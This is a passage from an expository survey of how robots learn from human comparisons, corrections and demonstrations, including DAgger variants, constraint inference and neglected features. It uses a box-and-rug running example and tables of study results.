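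Fifteen people also taught a real robot arm both ways, and they preferred giving one demonstration and answering 15 comparisons to giving five demonstrations. Many had struggled to steer the arm. But the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, or more than 11 minutes for all 15, and several participants complained about the wait.

In the same work, the robot subtracts a penalty for each question from the information it expects the answer to provide, and stops asking once even the best question scores below zero. Looking further ahead wouldn't change the decision, because no later question can be expected to provide more information than the best one available now. The designer has to decide how much of the person's time a bit of information is worth. If a bit is worth 20 seconds, a 10-second comparison has to provide at least half a bit.

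### Learning from all three kinds at once

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) lets the person use any of these three kinds of feedback. It turns each response into comparisons and uses these to train a neural network that scores trajectories. A demonstration has to score higher than slightly distorted copies of itself. A correction has to score higher than both its distorted copies and the stretch of movement it replaced. When the person compares two trajectories, the chosen one has to score higher. The network learns from the sum of the three errors, and a planner then finds the highest-scoring path.

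Mehta and Losey tested combinations of feedback with simulated people who taught a robot arm to carry coffee. With six responses in total, two of each of the three kinds led to better behaviour than six of one kind or three each of two kinds. Corrections alone also did better than demonstrations alone. They attribute this to timing, since the robot retrained between corrections but received all the demonstrations at once. Part of the advantage of corrections may therefore come from seeing what the robot has learned before giving more feedback, which could help with other kinds of feedback too.

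Fifteen real people then used this method and three others to teach a robot arm. This method had the lowest average error in all three tasks, though its lead over behavioural cloning was statistically significant in only one. The other methods differed in their algorithms as well as in the feedback they used, so the study doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing feedback types.

Another experiment, more relevant to side effects, simulated 500 people, each giving one demonstration and ten comparisons. When the robot's model included all three features that mattered, Bıyık and colleagues' method did better than the neural network. When one feature was missing, their robot got worse as it received more comparisons, because it treated answers about the missing feature as evidence about the other two. In the same way, a box-pushing robot that can't detect the rug but can measure its distance from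 the wall might wrongly infer that the person wants it to stay near the wall.

### A decision procedure

Someone teaching an agent can combine these results as follows:

1. Check that the agent's state records everything the feedback is likely to be about. If it doesn't, add the missing features or use a method that can learn them, because more answers may otherwise make the agent worse.
2. Have the person try a few questions of each kind. Time them, and repeat some to see how often the answers change.
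3. If the agent can't yet do the task, ask for one demonstration. If it can, let it follow its usual route, in simulation if the damage would be costly, and ask for corrections.
4. Group the other situations by their features and ask for approval of a few actions in each group. Ask more in groups where the answers contradict the agent's predictions.
5. If the agent still can't tell how much one goal should give way to another, ask for comparisons that differ mainly in that respect. Tell the person what the agent is unsure about, as Merker and colleagues did.
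6. After each batch, multiply the expected information from each kind of question by the chance of getting an answer, and divide by the time it takes. Ask the best one, or stop if even that isn't worth the person's time.

Steps 3 to 5 are a default order, and several conditions change it.

| Condition | Change |
|---|---|
| The person can't do the task, or the controls are awkward | Start with comparisons or approval instead of a demonstration |
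| Nobody can watch the agent | Replace corrections with approval of recorded or simulated actions |
| Every available route does some harm | Ask how severe the harm is, or use comparisons, because yes-or-no answers can't rank harms |
| The first demonstration is clumsy | Don't ask for more of the same; switch to comparisons |
| The agent will work in many places | Ask in a new place before asking more in the old one |
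| The person has time for a great many answers | Use more comparisons, which Larian and colleagues found leave the least reward ambiguity when feedback is unlimited |

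## Collecting corrections and learning from them

People usually correct an agent in rounds. The agent acts under its current policy, a person replaces some of what it does, and the designers retrain it on all the data collected so far before it acts again. The log should include the agent's behaviour before each intervention, its planned next moves, the moment the person stepped in, their replacement, and the moment they handed back control. Some learning rules use only the replacement, but designers should still record the rest because they can't reconstruct it later.

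Designers must also decide what triggers a correction. On a *fixed schedule*, the person supplies an action for every state the agent visits, or for every tenth one. With *human gating*, the person watching decides when to step in. With *robot gating*, as in ThriftyDAgger, the agent decides when to ask for help. Robot gating works poorly for side effects, because an agent with no information that rugs matter has no reason to ask before crossing one.

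### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, uses a fixed schedule. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published it in 2011 to deal with a weakness of behavioural cloning: a cloned policy's small errors take it into states the demonstrations never covered, where it makes bigger ones. DAgger therefore collects the person's actions in the states the agent really reaches:

1. Train a first policy on some demonstrations.
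2. Let the policy act, and record every state it visits.
3. Ask the person what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs of states and actions to all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection by supervised learning, and return to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the policy that does best on separate test data.

According to Spencer and colleagues, the number of expert labels grows only in proportion to the length of the task, whereas with plain imitation it can grow with the square of that length.

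Suppose the box-pushing robot learns this way and treats every square separately. On its first run it pushes the box straight across the room and over the rug, and the person labels all 12 states, marking column 5 "up". On the second run the robot moves up at column 5, but it has no labels for row 7, so it pushes the box over the rug again. The person gives 14 labels for that run and 16 for a third run, which goes through row 6. On the fourth run the robot avoids the rug. By then the person has given 42 labels, ten of them for states they had already labelled, and the robot has dirtied the rug three times.

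A robot that generalised from the surface type would need fewer rounds. It would still dirty the rug on the first run, because it keeps control while the person only says what they would have done. DAgger is therefore a poor way to teach a robot to avoid damage outside a simulator.

### Letting the person take over

In HG-DAgger, the human-gated variant that Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, the person takes over when the robot gets into trouble, steers it back and returns control. Only the stretches under human control go into the training data. With this method, the person stops the same robot at column 5 and says "up" three times in a single run, and the rug stays clean.

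There are other reasons for the change besides avoiding damage. DAgger requires labels in states that neither the person nor a good agent would ever enter, such as the middle of the rug. People also steer badly when their steering has no effect. Spencer and colleagues note that an expert who labels a moving vehicle without controlling it tends to respond late and then overcorrect. If the robot decides when to hand over control, people cope poorly with sudden requests for a single action, and rapid switching can make a vehicle unstable. Human gating lets the person choose a moment that suits them, but requires them to watch constantly.

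It also changes what the training data contain. Most of the examples in HG-DAgger show a person recovering from a bad situation. If the person steps in only once the box is already on the rug, the robot gets examples of leaving the rug but none of staying off it. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy can imitate such recoveries almost perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the situations that require them.

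### Copying, reweighting and comparing

DAgger and HG-DAgger both train the agent to copy the person's action, using the behavioural cloning loss given earlier. Copying requires no list of features and no model of the person's reasons.

A second rule adjusts the reward function. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan let a person push a robot arm while it moves. The robot bends its planned path to follow the push, compares the features of the two paths, and shifts its weights towards the corrected one:

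$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big]$$

Here $\xi_R$ is the path the robot had planned, $\xi_H$ is the corrected path, $\Phi$ gives a path's feature totals, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Bajcsy and colleagues write the rule for costs, so theirs has a minus sign. The robot then replans with the new weights and carries on.

In the invented room, replacing the straight route with the detour adds 6 moves and removes 4 squares of rug. Suppose the robot starts with a weight of −1 per move and 0 per square of rug, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. One correction gives

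$$(-1,\;0) + 0.1 \times (6,\;-4) = (-0.4,\;-0.4)$$

The robot now has a penalty for the rug, but the straight route still scores higher, at −6.4 against −7.2 for the detour. The correction has also cut the penalty for each move by more than half, although the person said nothing about speed.

The third rule treats the correction as a comparison between the corrected path and the planned one. With the Boltzmann-rational model and $\beta = 1$, a learning step on that comparison is

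$$\alpha\,(1-P)\,\big[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big]$$

where $P$ is the probability the robot had given to the person's choice. This is the same shift as before, multiplied by how surprising the correction was. Once the robot expects the person to prefer the detour, further corrections of the same kind barely move the weights, whereas the rule of Bajcsy and colleagues takes a full step every time.

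The comparison can cover whole paths or matching points along them. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tried both on recorded corrections of a robot arm in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. One version required the corrected path to score higher overall than the planned one. The other matched the two paths at 30 points and required the corrected path to score higher at each. The second version was far better at identifying where the person wanted the arm to go, probably because averaging over the whole path hides the stretch where the two differ most.

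### What the moment of intervention adds

All three rules can ignore when the person stepped in. Spencer and colleagues' method, Expert Intervention Learning, uses the timing as well. It learns a cost $Q(s,a)$ for each action, with a threshold $B$ between good enough and bad, and turns each episode into three kinds of constraint:

- For actions well before the intervention, $Q(s,a) \le B$, because the person let them pass.
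- For actions just before it, $Q(s,a) > B$.
- For actions the person took after it, $Q(s,a)$ must be lower than the cost of any alternative in that state.

The designer has to decide how long "just before" lasts. Spencer and colleagues used 15 steps, about three metres of driving, because their car planned that far ahead and had usually been heading for trouble over that distance. The right window for the box-pushing robot is a single move, the one onto the rug. Marking the three moves before it as bad would teach the robot to avoid bare floor.

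The researchers tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car. One expert taught it to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything.

| Method | Expert samples until collision-free | All samples until collision-free | Jerkiness of final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Never within 1,680 | Never within 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
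| The human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

With HG-DAgger, the car stopped colliding sooner but weaved, because most of the training examples came from abrupt rescues. Adding the timing made the steering much smoother but took twice as many samples in total. In simulation, though, the method with timing needed fewer samples of both kinds. The real-car result is only suggestive because it comes from one expert and one corner, but it fits the concern about training mainly on recoveries.

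In simulation, the researchers also varied how readily the expert intervened, and a level between the extremes worked best. An expert who intervened too readily kept the car from making mistakes it could learn from and had to supply more samples. An expert who hardly ever intervened gave the car too little to learn from.

Wang and Fitzgerald looked more closely at the moments before an intervention. They used 876 corrections, which they attribute to 120 people, although the study that collected the data describes 60. They turned these moments into comparisons under two hypotheses about the person's opinion of the robot's behaviour. In the first, it falls steadily until the person steps in, so each moment counts as better than the one after it. In the second, it rises to a peak and then drops.

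They tested the learned values by using them to infer the target position the person had in mind and to predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. They scored the first test by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true answer. The table gives the average errors, where lower is better, from the runs in which they chose their settings.

| Source of the comparisons | Inferring the target | Predicting the intervention |
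|---|---|---|
| Corrected against planned, whole paths | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected against planned, 30 points | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Run-up, opinion falls steadily | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Run-up, opinion peaks and then drops | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The 0.159 figure is striking because the values behind it came only from the movement before the intervention, without the correction itself, and still located the target fairly well. Comparing each moment only with the next worked better than comparing all pairs of moments. This suggests that the timing of an intervention reflects how the robot's behaviour was changing shortly beforehand more than how good it was overall.

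Wang and Fitzgerald then combined the best source from each side of the intervention. The combination did not significantly outperform the best single source on either test, but it did well on both, and it also worked for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Scrambling the order of the learned values made its predictions of the next intervention significantly worse, so the order was informative.

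The result is limited because the researchers used the true targets during training, which a robot in somebody's home would not have, and never used the learned values to control a robot. It is still unknown whether timing would reduce the number of later corrections.

### When people misjudge the robot

Timing is useful only if people step in for the right reasons. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the study behind those recordings, tested this with a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each participant supervised 64 attempts and could push the arm at any time. For half the participants, the arm's planned path would have succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts, and for the rest in only 25 per cent. The researchers also varied how the arm moved. *Predictable* motion took the short, efficient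 path, while *legible* motion exaggerated its direction early so that people could guess the goal.

The researchers expected people to trust a capable robot and correct it late. They found the opposite.

| Measure | Weak robot | Capable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people let happen | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at the correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
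| Path remaining at the correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a weak one the benefit of the doubt. Legible motion had no significant effect on how often people missed failures or corrected successes.

Because the weak robot failed so often, these rates imply that about 26 per cent of its uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with about 1 per cent for the capable robot. Wang and colleagues report 4 and 7 per cent instead, and advise designers to rely less on silence (the absence of a correction) when the robot is capable. Those figures don't fit the paper's error rates, so it is safer to conclude that silence is less reliable with a weak robot.

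The researchers propose giving less weight to a weak robot's movement before a correction and more to the correction itself, but they didn't test this. They also suggest that a capable robot could make occasional harmless mistakes on purpose to reduce needless corrections. But their results suggest that people who came to expect less of the robot might miss more real failures. A gentler measure would be to rely less on the absence of corrections early in a session, since participants missed more failures in the first half than in the second.

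### Corrections that change too much

A person who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop may also tilt the cup the arm is carrying. Similarly, in the detour example, one correction about the rug also weakened the penalty on moves. A second identical correction would change the weights to 0.2 per move and −0.8 per square of rug. The robot would then avoid the rug, but it would also earn a reward for every extra move, so it could do best by wandering indefinitely.

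Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018). The robot works out which single feature the person most likely meant to change and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, the number of rug squares changed most in proportion, from four to none, while the number of moves rose by half. If the robot updates only the rug weight, four corrections take it to −1.6, just enough to make the detour the better route, and the penalty on moves stays at −1. In their user study, people taught the robot better this way than when it updated every feature, especially when several features needed changing. The method can fail when a person wants to change two things with one push, though they can push again.

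### Late and exaggerated corrections

Some people are consistently slow to respond, and some turn the wheel too far. More data from the same person won't average out such habits, but a robot can learn to allow for them. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues first had participants give steering corrections on recorded drives for which a planning program had already computed the best steering. A neural network then used the differences between the two to learn each person's style and how to convert their steering into something closer to the best.

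The network learned from 76 people. Another 42 then did the same calibration drives and taught a simulated car to reach a ball without hitting obstacles. The conversion improved their steering labels by 37.6 per cent. Their cars reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with ordinary DAgger and 2.6 times as often as with behavioural cloning. The advantage over DAgger was larger for people who tended to respond late. Participants reported a lower workload, although they gave the same kind of corrections as with DAgger.

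The calibration needs tasks with a known right answer, which is reasonable for reaction time but not for values. Such a system would classify someone who doesn't mind a dirty rug as someone who corrects badly, and the conversion could replace their preference with the designer's.

### Corrections that are simply wrong

People also make isolated mistakes. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, offset them with a rough reward function that designers write by hand. The person looks at short clips of the agent's behaviour and may replace an action in them, and at most 1 per cent of all steps get a label. The agent learns from each correction by reducing

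$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a)\big] - Q(s,a_L)$$

where $Q$ is the value the agent gives to an action (here higher is better), $a_L$ is the person's action, and $\ell(a)$ is zero for that action and a fixed margin for all others. The loss reaches zero once the person's action beats every alternative by at least the margin. The agent then practises with the rough reward while keeping this loss, so that neither source of information fully replaces the other.

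In tests on simulated driving and two Atari games, the researchers replaced some of a simulated teacher's corrections with random actions. The agent still performed well when up to a quarter of the corrections were random. When half were random, it performed significantly better than the teacher. The researchers also ran a small test with real people, who gave fewer than 500 labels per task. The trained car crashed in 22 per cent of episodes, compared with 41 per cent for a policy that only copied the same labels.

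This remedy works when the person's errors and the reward function's errors occur in different situations. A reward for finishing quickly always favours crossing the rug, so it would counteract valid corrections about the rug as strongly as mistaken ones. In the game Seaquest, however, the rough reward did not properly credit rescuing divers, yet the agent trained with human corrections rescued 3.2 on average, compared with 1.9 for the simulated teacher. Corrections can therefore add a goal the reward leaves out, at least when pursuing it doesn't reduce the reward much.

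### Corrections in large robot systems

In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence used corrections to train a much larger model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). It is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The company pre-trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then specialised it for tasks such as folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes.

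After more demonstrations of the task, the robots practised it. People marked each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert watched and took over when something went wrong. A second model learned to predict how many steps remained until success. The researchers used it to label each action as better or worse than a set standard, then trained the robot on all the data with those labels. When the robot works, it gets the "better" label as an input and produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

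Corrections always received the "better" label, whatever the second model predicted. That is reasonable if the experts always correct well, as the researchers say. It would be risky with the novices in Smith and colleagues' experiment, whose corrections made a robot worse.

For box assembly, the team collected 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with interventions in each of two rounds. Hourly output fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level after the second. The final robot folded and labelled boxes within the time limit in about 90 per cent of attempts. Practice also more than doubled the hourly output for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate.

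The main experiments don't show how much of this came from the corrections. The researchers improved two tasks without corrections. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 unassisted attempts raised hourly output by 50 per cent. In another test, a robot often folded a shirt with its collar facing down. People marked attempts as failures if the collar was wrong, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Training on these marks, which are approval feedback on whole trajectories, removed a specific unwanted behaviour.

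Amin and colleagues give corrections a limited role. An expert can rescue a robot from large mistakes and show it solutions it wouldn't find alone. But these interventions disrupt the task, vary in quality even among experts, and do little to improve finer points such as speed, which the robot learns through practice.

The company's next model, $\pi_{0.7}$, is a single general model. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained it on demonstrations, corrective interventions, failed attempts and the earlier model's own practice runs. To stop it from imitating the failures, they labelled attempts with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, it is told to perform at quality 5 with no mistakes. Without further training for individual tasks, the model matched the specialised versions of $\pi^*_{0.6}$ and finished more laundry and boxes per hour. Performance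 fell when the researchers removed either the labels or the robots' own attempts. They don't report what happens without the interventions.

Other developers have made corrections optional. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on 16 two-armed robots that shared their experience of eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. People could intervene, but the robots learned mainly from whether each attempt succeeded. Their average success rate reached 95 per cent. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots improved a shared policy without any additional expert actions.

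Success marks can replace many corrections about how to do a task, but they help with side effects only if the person marking the attempt checks for damage. In the espresso task, spilling the coffee counted as a failure, so the marks discouraged it. A box delivered on time by way of the rug would count as a success unless the marking criteria covered the rug.

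## Collecting demonstrations and inferring what they rule out

A robot that learns from demonstrations can infer that something is off limits only when the person avoids an option that would otherwise have been attractive. For example, a person who pushes a box the long way round a rug probably has a reason for avoiding it. If the shortest route already misses the rug, the person may not have noticed it.

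### When avoiding the rug is evidence

The Boltzmann-rational model lets the robot calculate how strong the evidence is. Suppose the robot considers only two routes, one over the rug and one that stays clean. Each move costs 1, and $\beta$ is 1. If the rug is off limits, the person takes the clean route for certain. If it isn't, they take it with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{-c_{\text{clean}}}}{e^{-c_{\text{clean}}} + e^{-c_{\text{rug}}}}$$

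where $c$ is the cost of a route. If the robot starts with even odds, $n$ clean demonstrations raise the probability of a prohibition to $1/(1+p^n)$.

In the invented room, the rug covers rows 6 to 10 of columns 6 to 9. The table gives the results for three journeys along the rug's bottom edge.

| Journey | Cost over the rug | Cost of the clean route | Probability of a prohibition after one demonstration | After two |
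|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 10, column 4 to row 10, column 10 | 6 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Row 11, column 5 to row 10, column 10 | 6 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Row 11, column 4 to row 11, column 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

On the top journey, the person takes two extra moves to keep the rug clean. On the bottom one, the clean route is shorter anyway, so even ten demonstrations would raise the probability to only 0.78.

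The number of detours the robot needs to see also depends on its starting estimate. Each eight-move detour multiplies the odds that the rug is off limits by about 8.4. If the robot initially gives this a probability of one in a thousand, it takes four detours to raise that probability to 0.83. The calculation assumes that each demonstration is an independent decision, so it overstates the evidence when a person goes round the rug out of habit.

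How the robot counts routes can also change the answer. On the middle journey, five six-move routes touch the rug and only one avoids it. Counting all six separately gives 0.86 after one demonstration instead of 0.67. But Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) point out in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* that people see near-identical routes as a single option. The 0.86 is therefore probably too high.

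### Searching for the most likely prohibition

Usually the robot doesn't know in advance that the rug is the thing to ask about. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have it search through every state, action and feature that might be off limits. They assume that the robot knows the reward for the task itself. Under a set of prohibitions $C$, a permitted route $\xi$ with reward $R(\xi)$ has probability

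$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

and every other route has probability zero. $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted routes. Forbidding a route that people would often take removes a large term from $Z(C)$, which makes the demonstrated routes more probable. Forbidding an unattractive route changes almost nothing.

The search works as follows:

1. Calculate how often a person with no prohibitions would visit each state, take each action and encounter each feature.
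2. Discard any candidate prohibition that a demonstration breaks.
3. Add the remaining candidate that would eliminate the largest share of the expected routes.
4. Recalculate and repeat, until another prohibition barely improves the match between the predicted and demonstrated routes.

The stopping rule is essential because forbidding everything the person didn't do always fits the demonstrations best. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very permissive stopping rule, Scobee and Sastry's predictions matched the data closely, but many of the inferred prohibitions were false.

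In a test on 100 simulated journeys from the bottom left to the bottom right of a 9-by-9 grid, the method found prohibitions on a feature, an action and several states, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Travellers heading right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence was little evidence of a ban. Missing the ban does no harm on that journey, but a robot that later had to reach the top left corner could break it.

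Scobee and Sastry first used walks across the empty space to learn which routes people normally prefer. Sixteen volunteers then walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle, but it also wrongly marked three other squares as off limits.

The search also discards any prohibition that even one demonstration violates. If one person in a hundred cuts across a corner of the rug, the search discards the prohibition on crossing it. Allowing for occasional mistakes would avoid this. Suppose someone who respects the prohibition crosses the rug by mistake one time in twenty. After nine eight-move detours and one crossing, the odds would still favour a prohibition by millions to one.

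People may also keep their distance from the rug in case the box slips. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the method to actions with uncertain outcomes and estimate the person's tolerance for risk along with the prohibitions. Without an estimate of risk tolerance, the robot could mistake a safety margin for part of the forbidden area.

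### Prohibition or dislike

A detour could also reflect a mild dislike of dirt. If the person treats each square of rug as one extra move, the six-move route over four squares of rug counts as ten moves. They would then choose the eight-move detour with probability 0.88. Under a prohibition they would choose it with probability 1, so the demonstration barely distinguishes the two explanations.

A journey on which the clean route takes 16 moves would distinguish the mild dislike from a prohibition. A person with only the mild dislike would take that route about once in 400 attempts, so seeing them take it would be strong evidence of a prohibition.

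The difference between a prohibition and a penalty matters most when every route crosses the rug. A robot that has inferred a prohibition stops without delivering the box, while one that has inferred a penalty crosses as few squares as it can. Scobee and Sastry argue that prohibitions suit requirements such as not hitting pedestrians. Most people would probably accept some dirt on a rug if the alternative were bad enough, so a penalty seems the better model for the rug.

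### Alternatives that would have scored better

A robot arm has too many possible movements to list. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) therefore search for higher-scoring alternatives to the demonstrated behaviour. Their system first uses the demonstrations to learn to predict the effects of actions. It then makes small changes to short stretches of the demonstrated behaviour and predicts the result. If a changed version would have scored higher than the original, the system treats it as a probable violation, because the demonstrator passed up a better result. A neural network learns to classify these versions as off limits and the demonstrated behaviour as allowed, so nobody has to break a rule to supply training examples.

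Zhang and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator always finds the best permitted behaviour, any alternative that scores higher must break a prohibition. Real people miss shortcuts, and the Boltzmann-rational model allows for this. When a demonstrator makes two unnecessary moves, the model assigns a probability of 0.89 to a prohibition, which would be certain if the demonstrator were assumed to be perfect.

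In four simulated mazes, the researchers measured the overlap between the inferred forbidden area and the true one as a share of the area covered by either. It averaged 71 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for an earlier method that was also given imperfect behaviour, possibly including violations. In five simulated robot tasks, the new method led to 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than the earlier one. In three of the five, though, the robot lost some performance on the task or committed more violations than with another method.

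Like Scobee and Sastry's search, the main version of this method requires a known reward for the task. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that a mixture of unknown goals is more realistic than a known reward. The box-pushing robot nearly meets the requirement, because its designers gave it a penalty of 1 per move. But if the person also wants to avoid waking a baby, the robot may infer that the corridor outside the nursery is permanently off limits.

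### Choosing what to demonstrate

The rug calculation suggests choosing a start and goal for which the best route would run through whatever the robot should avoid. Someone teaching the robot to avoid the rug should start on one side of it, finish on the other, and go around it. To teach that a doormat is allowed, they should push the box over it when that is the shortest way, because one deliberate crossing is better evidence of permission than any number of journeys elsewhere.

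*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) automates the choice of which demonstrations to collect. The program uses existing demonstrations to estimate the boundary of the forbidden area and how uncertain each part of the estimate is. It picks an uncertain point and looks for a start and goal that would make the shortest safe path touch the boundary there. It updates its estimate after each new batch of demonstrations.

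In simulations of a wheeled vehicle, the program wrongly classified at most 0.4 per cent of test points as safe or unsafe, compared with between 0.9 and 5.1 per cent when starts and goals were random. With a simulated quadcopter, the error rate was 0.8 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for random starts and goals. The simulated demonstrations were short, safe paths computed by software, so these figures don't show how well the method copes with people's mistakes.

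Demonstrating close to a boundary is risky because a small slip can cause the damage the agent is being taught to avoid. For example, the demonstrator can reduce this risk by using a strip of tape on the floor in place of a valuable rug.

### How the inference goes wrong

| Problem | How it shows | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody demonstrated the situation | Reward functions that all fit the demonstrations choose different routes in a new room | A demonstration in that room |
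| Several reward functions explain the same behaviour | Moving a penalty from one object to another changes none of the predictions | Rearranging the room so that the explanations predict different routes |
| The robot treats acceptable alternatives as wrong | A later demonstration uses something the robot had ruled out | A stricter stopping rule and demonstrations from several people |
| The robot's model lacks a feature | An explanation works in one room and fails in another that looks the same to the robot | Asking the person for their reason and adding the feature |
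| The demonstrator is careless or unskilled | Repeated demonstrations differ, or the person rejects a replay of their own | Practice, an allowance for slips, or questions about neglected features |
| The demonstrator misunderstands how the world responds | The person wrongly predicts what an action will do | Correcting the belief or including it in the model |
| The robot can't separate goals from errors | Behaviour alone gives no sign | Stated assumptions about how people pursue goals |

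Situations missing from the demonstrations are easy to overlook because they produce no error message. Scobee and Sastry's search returns no prohibition for a place that no high-reward route passes through. The robot should treat such a place as unknown, not permitted.

More demonstrations in the same environment can't separate explanations that predict the same behaviour there, as Larian and colleagues proved for feedback from a single environment. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes how many methods choose the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the data. This discourages needless prohibitions, but it can't determine whether the vases or the rug is forbidden in the earlier example, because either explanation takes one prohibition. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using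 Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes how to infer one constraint from several tasks together, which helps if the tasks make different forbidden options tempting.

Using several demonstrators has a drawback. If one of them doesn't mind dirt and crosses the rug, a method that keeps only the prohibitions obeyed in every demonstration will drop the rule against crossing the rug for everyone. The designer should therefore record who gave each demonstration and find out whether an apparent violation was a mistake or reflected a different preference.

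### Finding the features people neglected

Someone demonstrating how to carry a coffee cup across a table might keep it upright every time, but pass 10 centimetres from a laptop in one demonstration and 40 in the next. They may not mind how close the cup comes to the laptop, or they may have concentrated so hard on the cup that they forgot about the laptop.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues represent this problem by replacing the single $\beta$ with one for each feature:

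$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along trajectory $\tau$, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently they attended to it. Behaviour depends only on the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$, so a feature the person forgot looks the same as one they don't care about.

The method uses the fact that people who control a feature tend to keep it within a narrow range:

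1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this variation with simulated behaviour that either pursues or ignores the feature. The simulations show how much variation is normal for distances, angles and so on.
3. It names the features that people probably neglected, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations that take them into account.
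4. It learns from both sets of demonstrations. For a neglected feature, it gives the original set a low $\beta_i$ and the new set a high one. For the other features, it does the reverse.

In simulation, a robot arm started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then received up to five more. It generally recovered the reward better when its requests targeted neglected features than when they were about random ones. When the researchers added irrelevant objects, such as a fork and a bowl, a language model removed them from the list before the robot looked for neglected features.

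The 12 people whose workload scores came up earlier guided a real arm by hand under three conditions. The robot gave no guidance, performed the movement its learned reward currently favoured, or named the neglected feature. The researchers added the new demonstrations to a fixed set of earlier ones and measured how much the quality of the behaviour favoured by the learned reward changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

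| Condition | Average change |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot performed its current best movement | −0.016 |
| The robot named the feature | +0.021 |
| The robot named the feature, but learned without separate weights | −0.017 |

The additional demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse unless the robot both named the feature and used separate weights. When the researchers applied the weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. Most of the measurable benefit therefore came from the weights. The explanation justified using them, because without it the robot has no good reason to assume that people attended to that feature.

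The explanation changed what people did. They overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the feature the robot had named, but after watching its movement they often picked the wrong feature. They also became less consistent about the features the robot hadn't named. It would therefore be a mistake to learn from the new demonstrations as if people had attended to every feature.

The explanation didn't significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. Some found a mistake easier to fix when they saw it than when it was described to them.

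The study doesn't show that the robot can find neglected features in real people's demonstrations, because the researchers always supplied the correct feature. They also told participants all four goals in advance. In a home, a person might care about something that isn't on the robot's list, or that a language model removes from the list because it is so unusual. Variation also can't reveal a neglected feature if the room keeps that feature constant. If every demonstration takes place far from the laptop, the distance may stay steady even though nobody is paying attention to it.

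### Mistaken beliefs about the world

A careful demonstrator can still mislead the robot by misjudging what an action will do. Suppose the person wrongly thinks that a box gets stuck on rugs, so they expect the six-move route over the rug to take ten moves. They don't mind dirt, but they take the eight-move detour because it seems faster. A robot that assumes they know the true number of moves concludes with probability 0.89 that the rug is off limits. If it took the mistaken belief into account, the probability would be only 0.53.

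Shaheen and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect feedback in a randomised trial with 211 people. Participants helped plan routes for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. They first saw either grassy or icy ground. The researchers then told some of them that the ground was stable and others that tiles beside the holes were slippery. The goal stayed the same. Nobody saw the elf carry out a plan, so participants couldn't correct their beliefs by watching.

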